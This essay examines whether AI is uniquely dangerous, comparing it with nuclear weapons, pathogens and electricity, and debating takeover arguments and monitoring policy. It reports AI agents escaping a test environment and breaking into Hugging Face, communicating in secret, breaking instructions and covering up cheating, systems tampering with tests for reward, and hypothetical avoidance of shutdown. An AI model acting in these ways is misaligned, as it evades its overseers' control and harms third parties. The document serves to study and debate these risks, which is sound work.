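# Is AI uniquely dangerous among powerful technologies, and should fear of it lead to close monitoring rather than a ban?

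## What does it mean to call AI uniquely dangerous?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work for which people need intelligence, such as translating a contract or writing software. In public debate, the term now mostly refers to large general-purpose models that learn from enormous quantities of text, images and code, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Leaders of both companies have publicly endorsed the view that AI could cause human extinction. Other people of similar standing in the field think this fear is ridiculous.

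People disagree about whether AI is "uniquely dangerous" partly because they mean different things by the phrase. It can mean that the worst outcome is worse than with other technologies (severity), that it would come about in a new way (mechanism), that the usual controls would not work (governability), or that AI therefore needs an exceptional response (policy). People shift between these meanings, often within a sentence, and many of the shifts are hard to notice because the policy claim is presented as following from the others.

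### Models, agents and the road to release

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that an automatic process adjusts during training, rather than from rules that people write line by line. According to Infostart's *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's research chief, describes such systems as grown more than designed, and training as an experiment that sometimes surprises the developers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, so the term applies to different systems as newer ones appear.

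An AI agent is a system that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. If someone asks about a train journey, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent can open the railway's site, compare fares and buy the ticket. Most agents consist of a frontier model and software that lets it act. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually does harm only when a person acts on it.

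Training begins with pretraining, in which engineers feed the model massive amounts of text, images and code. Further training then shapes how the model behaves, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a scoring rule rewards successful attempts. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue compared pretraining to building a brain that somebody else then teaches to behave in the real world. After training, staff and sometimes outsiders test what the model can do and whether it misbehaves, ideally in an environment without internet access. Internal deployment follows, when the company's employees use the model for real work, such as writing code. Finally, the company releases the model to the public, sometimes after releasing it to a few customers first.

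In practice the stages overlap, and an AI system can harm outsiders before it is released. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 some 700 OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

It also matters whether a risk is catastrophic or existential. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very many deaths or the collapse of vital systems such as power and food supply. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Black Death was catastrophic but not existential, because it killed about a third of Europe's people, perhaps more, and Europe recovered. An existential disaster could also involve few deaths, if people lived on but never regained control of their own future.

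### Two warnings, three years apart

The best-known sentence in this debate is the *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023. The statement calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta had not signed at publication, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

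The sentence doesn't give a probability or a date, explain how extinction would happen, or propose any remedy beyond making the risk a priority. Signatories of a separate open letter had called for a pause in AI development two months earlier, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), and a person could sign one without agreeing to the other. The organisers said they wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many of their colleagues shared the worry. A short text suits that aim because people who disagree on other questions can still sign it.

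The word "alongside" is important because it puts AI in a class that already has members. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, even found some encouragement in this grouping. He said in the press release that the world had cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war, and that AI needs the same level of effort.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." That would make AI more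 dangerous than nuclear weapons or laboratory pathogens.

Coxon's claim is narrower than the headlines suggested. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him telling CNN that there is no risk of extinction "right now", and that the worst current models could do is hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. He fears systems that nobody has built yet. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, but he did not call it a sham, a distinction that Stanciuc (2026) draws in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

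His phrase "level of danger" is still ambiguous. It could mean how bad the worst outcome is, or a combination of how bad and how likely it is. If two technologies could each end civilisation, their worst outcomes are equally bad, but the one more likely to do so is more dangerous.

### The dispute that followed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems behave as humans intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about what the builders believe. He estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at above ten per cent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also backed the thread, in posts that LBC reproduced in *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and leaders of rival companies joined him in calling for a slower pace. President Trump answered that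 a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at "0%" and argued for relying on existing laws rather than new AI regulation (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had "zero concerns" about extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Some supporters of fast development attacked Coxon personally and described his departure as part of a plot to secure rules that would favour the largest companies.

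The resignation mostly added testimony about what researchers believe. Coxon rejects the name "whistleblower" because, by his own account, he gave away no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. The replies from Hubinger and Marks make it hard to maintain that he invented the fear, but they don't settle whether it is justified. The science writer Philip Ball objects to treating the fear as evidence that it is justified. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) complains that commentators assumed the people making the technology must know best, and that the industry has long set the terms of the debate. He criticizes this framing more than any particular estimate of the probability.

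The public had been uneasy about AI for some time. A Blue Rose Research poll of roughly 2,300 people, dated 9 September, found that 64 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The three-point gap means very little, because the two questions differ and critics say Blue Rose asked leading questions.

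### Four claims that come apart

Extinction is the most severe outcome possible, so any two technologies that could cause it are equally severe. Anyone who calls AI uniquely severe must therefore argue that no other technology could cause extinction. Otherwise, the claim is about likelihood. The 2023 signatories did not argue that other technologies were incapable of causing extinction, and did not need to. People who agree on severity can still disagree about how to respond. Coxon left the industry, while Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, which he believes is trying its best, though he concedes that it has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

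One way AI could be uniquely dangerous is in its mechanism, meaning how it would lead to disaster. In Coxon's version, a system improves itself faster than people can supervise it and ends up able to outwit them. A warhead does not do this, and the psychologist Steven Pinker and the essayist Scott Alexander have argued about whether the difference is real and important. But a person can reject this picture and still want urgent action. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat*, for example, accepts that advances in AI demand urgent policy but treats the comparison with a sudden nuclear attack as misleading. It considers nuclear winter a better model, with slow and uncertain cascades through global systems, and gives disinformation and polarisation as present examples.

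In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) expects that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if it did not, people would have other powerful AI systems on their side. He worries instead about people using AI to hurt one another, and he still sees great value in domestic and international political solutions.

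Governability is whether the usual tools (testing before sale, isolation, inspection, liability and treaties) would work. Coxon and LeCun draw opposite conclusions about this from the July break-in. Coxon called it a "warning shot". LeCun maintains that the agents did what their designers had built them to do, in environments that were not properly isolated, and that better security would have prevented the trouble, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. The break-in shows that one leading company's isolation failed, but not whether good isolation would contain a much more capable system, which is what the two men disagree about.

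Controls can also fail for reasons that have little to do with machines. Stanciuc describes a trap in which everyone involved appears to believe the risk is real, but nobody believes they can stop alone because a less worried competitor would take the lead. This is a serious governability problem, but it is not unique to AI, since arms races had it long before computers existed.

Someone could accept Pachocki's view that AI is dangerous through a new mechanism, and even that controls on it are weak, and still not know whether to speed up or slow down its development. He finds the speed of progress alarming, urges extraordinary caution, and thinks that the more a system exceeds human ability, the harder it becomes to tell what it can do. But he also sees an argument for continuing rapid development, since defenders may need advanced AI to protect infrastructure against other AI.

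### What people propose to do

The proposals fall roughly into four kinds:

- Prohibition. Governments forbid anyone to build or use systems above some level of capability, either for good or until developers meet a stated condition.
- Deliberate slowing. Development continues at a pace that companies agree on or governments impose, so that safety research can catch up. Amodei wants a coordinated worldwide slowdown together with strict government control of frontier models, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026).
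- Monitored deployment. Companies put models to use, while they and outside bodies watch for trouble and keep the power to restrict or withdraw a model.
- Ordinary law, sector by sector. Medical regulators deal with AI in hospitals, financial regulators with AI in banks, and courts apply existing liability. Huang's position belongs here, and LeCun's is close to it: he wants rules for concrete applications and none aimed at research as such.

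A ban, a slowdown and monitoring can be combined. Coxon is optimistic about coordination between companies, but has said that preventing a global race may require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban would prohibit one activity, slow the field as a whole and leave existing models in use, where they could still be monitored. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, he acknowledged that AI could bring immense benefits and asked the leading developers to slow down, as Boursorama reported in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). At the same hearing, he called loss of control the more likely result of the present course and extinction a possible consequence of it, distinguishing two forms of existential risk.

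The security experts in Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, argue that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Oversight and panic can both produce strict rules, so the difference lies in what moves the strictness. Monitoring is calibrated when its strictness rises and falls with evidence, and when the people in charge have agreed in advance what they will do about a given finding. A finding with a response attached to it is a trigger. A regulator and a company might agree, for instance, that if an agent leaves its test environment the company stops all runs of that kind until outside engineers have checked the repair. (Forecasters use "calibrated" in another sense: events to which a calibrated forecaster gives ten per cent happen about one time in ten.)

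Monitoring is alarmed when its strictness follows how frightened people are, and calibrated when it follows the evidence. In the summer of 2026, a calibrated scheme would have tightened in July, when the agents got out. In September it would have stayed the same unless its designers had already decided to count insiders' testimony as evidence, because Coxon's posts contained no new measurement of any model. An alarmed scheme would have done most of its tightening in September. Neither term implies a particular level of strictness, so calibrated monitoring can be severe enough to take a profitable model off the market, and alarmed monitoring can become lax once press coverage fades.

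## How does AI compare with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and electricity?

Jacob Coxon claims that no other human activity is as dangerous as AI, and testing that claim requires comparing AI with other activities. People who fear AI usually compare it with nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, while people who don't are more likely to compare it with electricity. The table covers eight properties that affect how much harm a technology can do and how well anyone can control it. The entries for AI describe the systems of 2026, not a future superintelligence.

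| Property | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it does harm | Blast, fire and radiation, then famine | Infection that spreads by itself | Shock, fire, power failure | Indirectly: hacked systems, help with weapons, decisions that people hand over to it |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Samples and laboratory skill | Nothing rare | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
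| Cost of a copy | High, with new fissile material for each warhead | Almost nothing | High, with new plant and wires | Almost nothing for the file, but running it takes chips |
| Owners | Nine states | State, university and company laboratories | Public and private utilities | Mostly companies, and anyone at all once a model is public |
| Defence | Partial at best | Possible but slow | Cheap and routine | Good for software with frequent updates, poor for old infrastructure |
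| Warning | Years for a new arsenal, minutes for an attack | Days or weeks, once people fall ill | Most faults show at once | Uneven: tests reveal some dangers before release |
| Reversal | States can dismantle warheads but not undo their use | Nobody can recall a release, though outbreaks end | Operators can switch it off, at great cost | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, not one that people have downloaded |
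| Benefit and danger in one product | Partly | In research, but not in a finished weapon | Yes | Yes |

### How the harm happens

Most deaths in a nuclear war might come from starvation far from any explosion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity* (2024) cites a study which estimated that soot from a war between the United States and Russia would cause food shortages that could kill over five billion people. A pathogen doesn't need an arsenal because it multiplies in the people it infects. Electricity also kills, but its victims are usually close to the fault.

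AI has no single typical way of causing harm. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe several routes to disaster, and in many of them the direct cause of death is something else, such as a virus that a model helped terrorists design or a water plant whose sensor readings an attacker has falsified. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and argue that a similar group with AI assistance could do far worse. A 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argues that AI is not itself a weapon. It describes AI as one of several things that make such weapons easier to acquire, as a larger supply of physics PhDs would, and says it was still uncertain whether the danger was real or hypothetical.

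Both descriptions could be accurate. But if the worst harm from AI comes through a pathogen, the outcome is about as severe as that pathogen, and AI affects its likelihood by changing how many people could make one. Loss of control over an AI system would be a new kind of event, although the simplest takeover story that Hendrycks and his co-authors tell also ends with the system using bioweapons.

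### Chips as the new uranium

Among the inputs to AI, chips are the most like uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares the two step by step. Mines produce ore, mills turn it into yellowcake powder, and centrifuges enrich it to a level suited to either a reactor or a bomb. In AI, factories turn materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders may be able to monitor them. The comparison isn't exact, because a chip is more like a centrifuge, and the material it processes is data.

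Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. The Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. By contrast, Sastry and his co-authors count between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates governments' nuclear export controls.

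AI chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material, and smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale. Inspecting data centres doesn't solve the detection problem. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that no physical trace distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure how enriched uranium is.

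Inspectors could check for hidden computing by measuring how much power the machines draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount of hidden computing that a power record cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. For Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, the figure was 1.16 in the worst case, which is more than the whole declared capacity. An owner who arranged the hidden work to match the expected energy use could conceal at least 0.41. The figure fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work. Power records are therefore weak evidence by themselves and much better evidence when combined with intrusive access, which a rival state is likely to refuse.

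Chip controls also work only for large amounts of computing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), verifying the use of a few dozen AI chips would require making sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 high-end gaming cards. And as hardware and software improve, small machines can do more. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing may influence when and to whom a capability spreads, rather than whether it spreads.

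AI Frontiers goes further and argues that AI requires no input that a group of states could reliably keep from everyone else. This seems too strong for the largest training runs, which still need enormous numbers of chips from very few suppliers, but it is about right for smaller runs.

### A file that anyone can copy

Training an AI model produces numbers called weights, which a developer can store as an ordinary digital file. Someone who obtains the file doesn't need the chips that produced it, because running a model takes much less computing than training it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent. Bomb designs have leaked, but a design is often not enough, since the builder still needs fissile material. Weights are closer to a finished product than to a design, and a person of moderate technical skill who has them can skip training, the most expensive step. Sastry and his co-authors consider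 this a significant threat to any regime that governs AI by controlling chips.

Companies release some model weights on purpose, and thieves may steal others. In either case, the developer can't recall the copies or rely on the model's built-in refusals. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) explains that a user can cheaply remove common guardrails by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on new data.

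A government could ban the publication of a model's weights, but a law does little to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping weights in a few physical locations and warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to build. Until then, a ban on releasing weights protects mainly against people who would obey it or who can't steal the weights.

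### Owners, defenders and second chances

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. AI belongs mostly to companies. According to Klyman and Piliero, firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. They describe AI development as diffuse, but also say that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing. Both can be true because very few organisations can build a frontier model, while many can download one from a generation earlier.

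As AI Frontiers notes, even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so what matters most is whether a state has one at all. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, like that of engines or electricity, which makes it hard to say where a prohibition should begin.

Some uses of AI are easier to defend against than others. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) judges missile defence to be partly effective at best, and cures for a new pathogen arrive only after the pathogen does. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI often favours attackers too, because power and water systems run old software that operators can't easily stop and repair. However, they concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. They would spread a technology widely where defence has the advantage and restrict it where a catastrophic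 attack does. By that rule, the same model could deserve wide release for one ability and tight restriction for another, but a company that publishes the model's weights releases both abilities.

Other states can usually detect a new nuclear weapons programme early because they notice the reactors, fuel and centrifuges it requires. An attack would come with almost no warning, since a ballistic missile crosses an ocean in about half an hour and SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* puts 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert. AI developers can test a model before its release, but it is difficult to know what a good result means. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, with AI, where no comparable method detects a harmful outcome before it occurs.

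States can reverse a nuclear build-up, though not a nuclear war. The world total of warheads is still declining, even though the number in military stockpiles grew by roughly 130 during 2025. A company can shut down an AI model that runs on its own machines if it is willing to accept the losses, which may grow as people come to depend on AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject the comparison between AI and electricity, but on this point they compare AI with a power grid, which nobody can turn off without immense losses. They say the same could become true of AI.

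Klyman and Piliero think nuclear technology has a hard line between its beneficial and dangerous uses, which AI lacks. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. They draw the line too sharply, since France extracts plutonium for civil reactors, but it does give inspectors something to look for. With AI, the same model that helps chemists find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Electricity has no such line either, but societies manage without one because a person who misuses an electric current can rarely hurt more than a few people.

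### What researchers do with the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Researchers usually justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, affect the balance of power, and could cause global harm. They also list differences: AI is software, develops faster, belongs mainly to private industry, and is hard to monitor, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

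Her main finding is that much of this research doesn't need the two technologies to be alike. Researchers can use concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and the arms race, to state exactly how AI competition differs. One group combined the concepts of an arms race and a patent race and found that investment in safety can increase overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Nuclear history also provides warnings, and it makes radical ideas respectable, since serious people proposed international control of dangerous materials in the 1940s.

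This is a fair defence of the literature, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, because even the differences count as instructive. That may be fine for a researcher, but a minister deciding whether to fund an inspectorate needs to know which properties make inspection work. Hatz's selection also favours the analogy. She left out works that discuss it without engaging closely with a nuclear case, or that make no recommendation, so critics who briefly dismiss the comparison as worthless are likely to be missing.

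She reports other limits too. There is only one nuclear history, so nobody can test how different choices would have turned out, and the surviving record may be biased. "The nuclear analogy" also covers very different things, from physicists' secrecy in 1939 to the liability of power stations. Work on domestic safety rules is fairly optimistic, while work on international institutions often raises the problem of verification. Even the most popular parallel, the arms race, is disputed. Klyman and Piliero list arms races among the features nuclear weapons and AI share, but most scholars in the review avoid that label for AI competition as a whole because AI isn't a specific weapon.

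### Rival comparisons

Hendrycks and colleagues put AI in a class with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They are right that states want it, that it has peaceful and violent uses, and that one of its inputs, chips, can be controlled for now. Chemical weapons are a good comparison for that last point, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also treats control of their ingredients as a strong model for control of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues derive a form of deterrence from the nuclear case, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the project. This depends on rivals having warning of the bid, and the nuclear comparison is weakest there. Satellites can spot a large data centre but can't show what it is computing, and progress in AI has no clear counterpart to a first test explosion.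 Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it. Their own scheme can tolerate more uncertainty, since spies don't need a rival's consent, but it still requires states to know roughly what their rivals are doing.

Critics of the comparison with electricity say it hides the security risks. Its defenders say that both are general-purpose technologies, used across the whole economy, and that both have some harmless applications and some risky ones. *The old AI lessons for AI governance from early electricity* draws on early electrical standards for this reason, though its two authors aren't historians, and one thinks the paper probably contains an important error. The comparison is accurate in that both technologies have a wide range of uses and the same product can bring both benefit and danger. But the usual conclusion, that rules for each sector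 will be enough, also requires harm to stay roughly where the technology is used, and someone who misuses a downloaded model can be on another continent from the victims.

Emilia Javorsky's *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* argues that biotechnology is the better comparison. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for an AI pause. She regards nuclear power as a cautionary tale because few countries want it, though by her figures it is over 600 times safer than oil. She blames this on people having learned of the bomb first and on the accidents that followed. In biology, she argues, prohibitions, regulation and professional norms limit the pace of development without preventing successes such as the mRNA vaccines. Pathogens do resemble AI in being accessible and hard to contain. But she attributes the ban on biological weapons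 to the superpowers' shared view that these weapons served nobody's interest. The similar agreement she hopes for would need governments to think the same of AI, but few do, and this is the biggest difference between the two.

Klyman and Piliero use cyberspace and outer space as models, because states have accepted limits on their behaviour there without giving up capabilities. In 2015, for example, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations. The Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. Limits on behaviour suit a technology that is hard to contain, but they work less well when no state chose the behaviour, as with an anonymous user of a downloaded model or the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

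Stanford FSI prefers to compare AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. This is not necessarily a milder view of AI, since famine in a nuclear winter could kill far more people than the blasts. The comparison helps explain how harm from AI could spread. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) develops a similar idea, in which many local disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock brings down several systems at once. But preventing nuclear war would prevent nuclear winter. If AI harms accumulate from many small sources, there is no single event to prevent, and a policy designed around one would miss most of the problem.

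Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses several comparisons instead of choosing one. He likens AI to nuclear technology in its irreversible risks and to the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and he also sees it as a continuation of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. He takes comfort that societies have eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval, including the exchange of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. But European diseases killed most of the indigenous people of the Americas, so how reassuring this is depends heavily on whose institutions did the absorbing. His five tests for telling an ordinary technology from a break with history are more useful than the comparisons, because evidence can answer the questions they pose, while an analogy can only suggest questions. One is whether AI systems materially improve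 their own training without human oversight, and another is whether harm grows faster than oversight can reduce it.

### Where AI stands apart

AI isn't the only technology that threatens enormous numbers of people. Nuclear weapons certainly could kill billions, and an engineered pathogen might. Other technologies are also cheap to copy, owned by private companies, hard to defend against, or both beneficial and dangerous in the same product. No single one of these properties makes AI unique.

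AI is unusual in combining models that are cheap to copy with commercial reasons to spread them. When developers distribute a model's weights, they can't undo the spread. Pathogens are also cheap to copy, but nobody makes money by sending dangerous ones to millions of customers. Electricity reaches nearly everyone, but a utility can cut the supply, and each kilowatt-hour can be used only once. A model that stays on the company's own machines is less unusual, because it is closer to a service that the provider can suspend.

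Every new nuclear warhead needs more fissile material, so controlling that material limits both who can start an arsenal and how far it can grow. Controlling chips, by contrast, limits who can train a frontier model far more than who can use one afterwards. AI can also increase the danger from pathogens by helping someone design a virus, which a warhead cannot do. An AI agent can take steps that no person chose, which warheads, viruses and electricity cannot do in anything like the same sense.

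## Why might AI be dangerous in a way that no earlier technology was?

When an AI agent takes a step that no person chose, the usual result is a nuisance, such as the wrong train ticket. Some researchers think the same property could eventually cost humanity control of its own future, and their argument doesn't apply to warheads, viruses or power stations. It isn't new. Ball points to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a notable early warning. The bluntest version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With its steps separated, the argument runs like this:

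1. AI systems can become more capable than people at most tasks.
2. Capable systems can pursue goals.
3. Developers can't yet specify those goals reliably, or check which goals a system has.
4. Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better by keeping its resources and avoiding shutdown. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
5. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could therefore take control, and people would get no second attempt.

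The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has attacked this argument for years. In remarks published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he calls it a chain of abstract reasoning with one dubious assumption after another. Doubts about each step do compound. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the conclusion gets about 3 per cent. But 3 per cent would still be an enormous risk of losing the future, so a critic needs more than mild doubt about each step.

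In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the argument seriously, challenged Pinker to a public debate about it. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and explained why he finds most doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander answered with a letter, and Pinker replied in November. Their disagreement is easier to judge premise by premise.

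### Can machines outdo people at most tasks?

Pinker objects that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In the passage Alexander quotes from the letter, Pinker describes any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and limited by its need for knowledge that only observation and experiment can supply. He made the same argument in 2022 on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, where he wrote that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. A basketball strategy that is smart under professional rules can be stupid under college rules.

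Alexander thinks the argument doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that the process that produced the improvement is still running. He also cites evidence that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the shared component *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), from grammar and trivia to software engineering. This means that a model's position on one scale can be used to predict most of how it will do on a given test. The research group Epoch publishes an index of AI capability based on a similar idea.

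This is good evidence that AI skills tend to improve together, but it doesn't show that intelligence is one thing inside the models. Newer models have usually had more computing power, more data and better engineering, so their scores on different benchmarks could rise together even if the underlying skills had little in common. A common factor among benchmarks also can't cover abilities that no benchmark measures. The writer Richard Hanania suspects that long arguments over *g* have primed people to imagine a single scale for all species and machines. Still, the premise is about most tasks, and researchers can check it task by task without deciding whether intelligence is one thing.

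Alexander's best reply comes from *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues argue that machines can never be larger than people because size isn't a single quantity. A snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing in it. But a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Words such as "big" and "intelligent" are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones.

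The parody refutes the claim that "more intelligent than people" means nothing. It doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments, since a machine can't find out for certain how a new drug behaves in a human liver by reasoning alone. The need for experiments limits how quickly a machine could turn intelligence into power, but human scientists have to run them too, so it is a poor reason to think machines will stay behind people.

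Alexander expects AI progress to level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason for it to stop just short of human ability. He points out that Pinker doubted further improvement at several earlier stages, including in 2022, when models still failed at adding one trophy to two. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of press coverage of the letter.

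The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or even whether one is possible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He is right that no one has a proven method. But confident claims about what larger models will never do have often been wrong, and Pinker's concession is one more reason to be wary of them. Alexander's extrapolation has been more accurate so far, though a trend through GPT-6 can't guarantee what GPT-9 will be like.

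### Goals without desires

A chess program has a goal in the limited sense that it chooses moves that lead to winning and adjusts them when its opponent does something unexpected. Yudkowsky and Soares think it doesn't matter whether the chess program Stockfish really "wants" to win. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether an AI system wants anything matters for predicting its behavior, and that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument only makes sense if machines come to have something like real wants.

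The objection fails for chess, because anyone can predict that Stockfish will protect its queen without having a view on whether it is conscious. But Stockfish also illustrates a gap in the takeover argument. Its goal covers only the game, so it doesn't try to stop its owner from closing the laptop. The argument requires systems whose goals extend to the machines they run on and the people who supervise them. Whether a system's goals extend that far depends on what it has learned to take into account when it chooses what to do, not on whether it is conscious.

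Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two sceptics of p(doom) (slang for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe), finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in acted of their own volition. Yet it also describes agents that communicated in secret, violated instructions and covered up cheating, and it argues that software needn't be autonomous to do terrible damage. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Jesse Singal reads the same incident as a small instance of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which is agents that bear no malice towards anyone but are willing to break the law to complete a task. The two accounts are compatible. The agents' behaviour matters more to the premise than whether "volition" is the right word for it, and their goal plainly extended beyond the test environment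 that was supposed to contain them.

### Saying what you want, and checking that you got it

Developers mostly train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it, and the score is a stand-in for what they want. This can go wrong because the score rewards the wrong thing, as when a system earns points for passing tests and learns to tamper with the tests. It can also go wrong when the score is fine but the system learns a different aim that happened to earn the same points. Similarly, a pupil who loves mathematics and a pupil who only wants good marks may hand in identical homework, and the teacher finds out which is which when the marks stop counting.

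Checking an AI system's goals is difficult because many different goals fit the same good behaviour. A system that could recognise a test might also behave well for as long as its makers could still correct it.

The worry is older than modern AI. Pinker himself, in an essay on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, credits him with an early warning about what researchers now call the value-alignment problem. Wiener compared a machine that learns and makes its own decisions to a djinnee, a spirit in folklore that grants wishes in ways that can turn out badly for the person who makes them.

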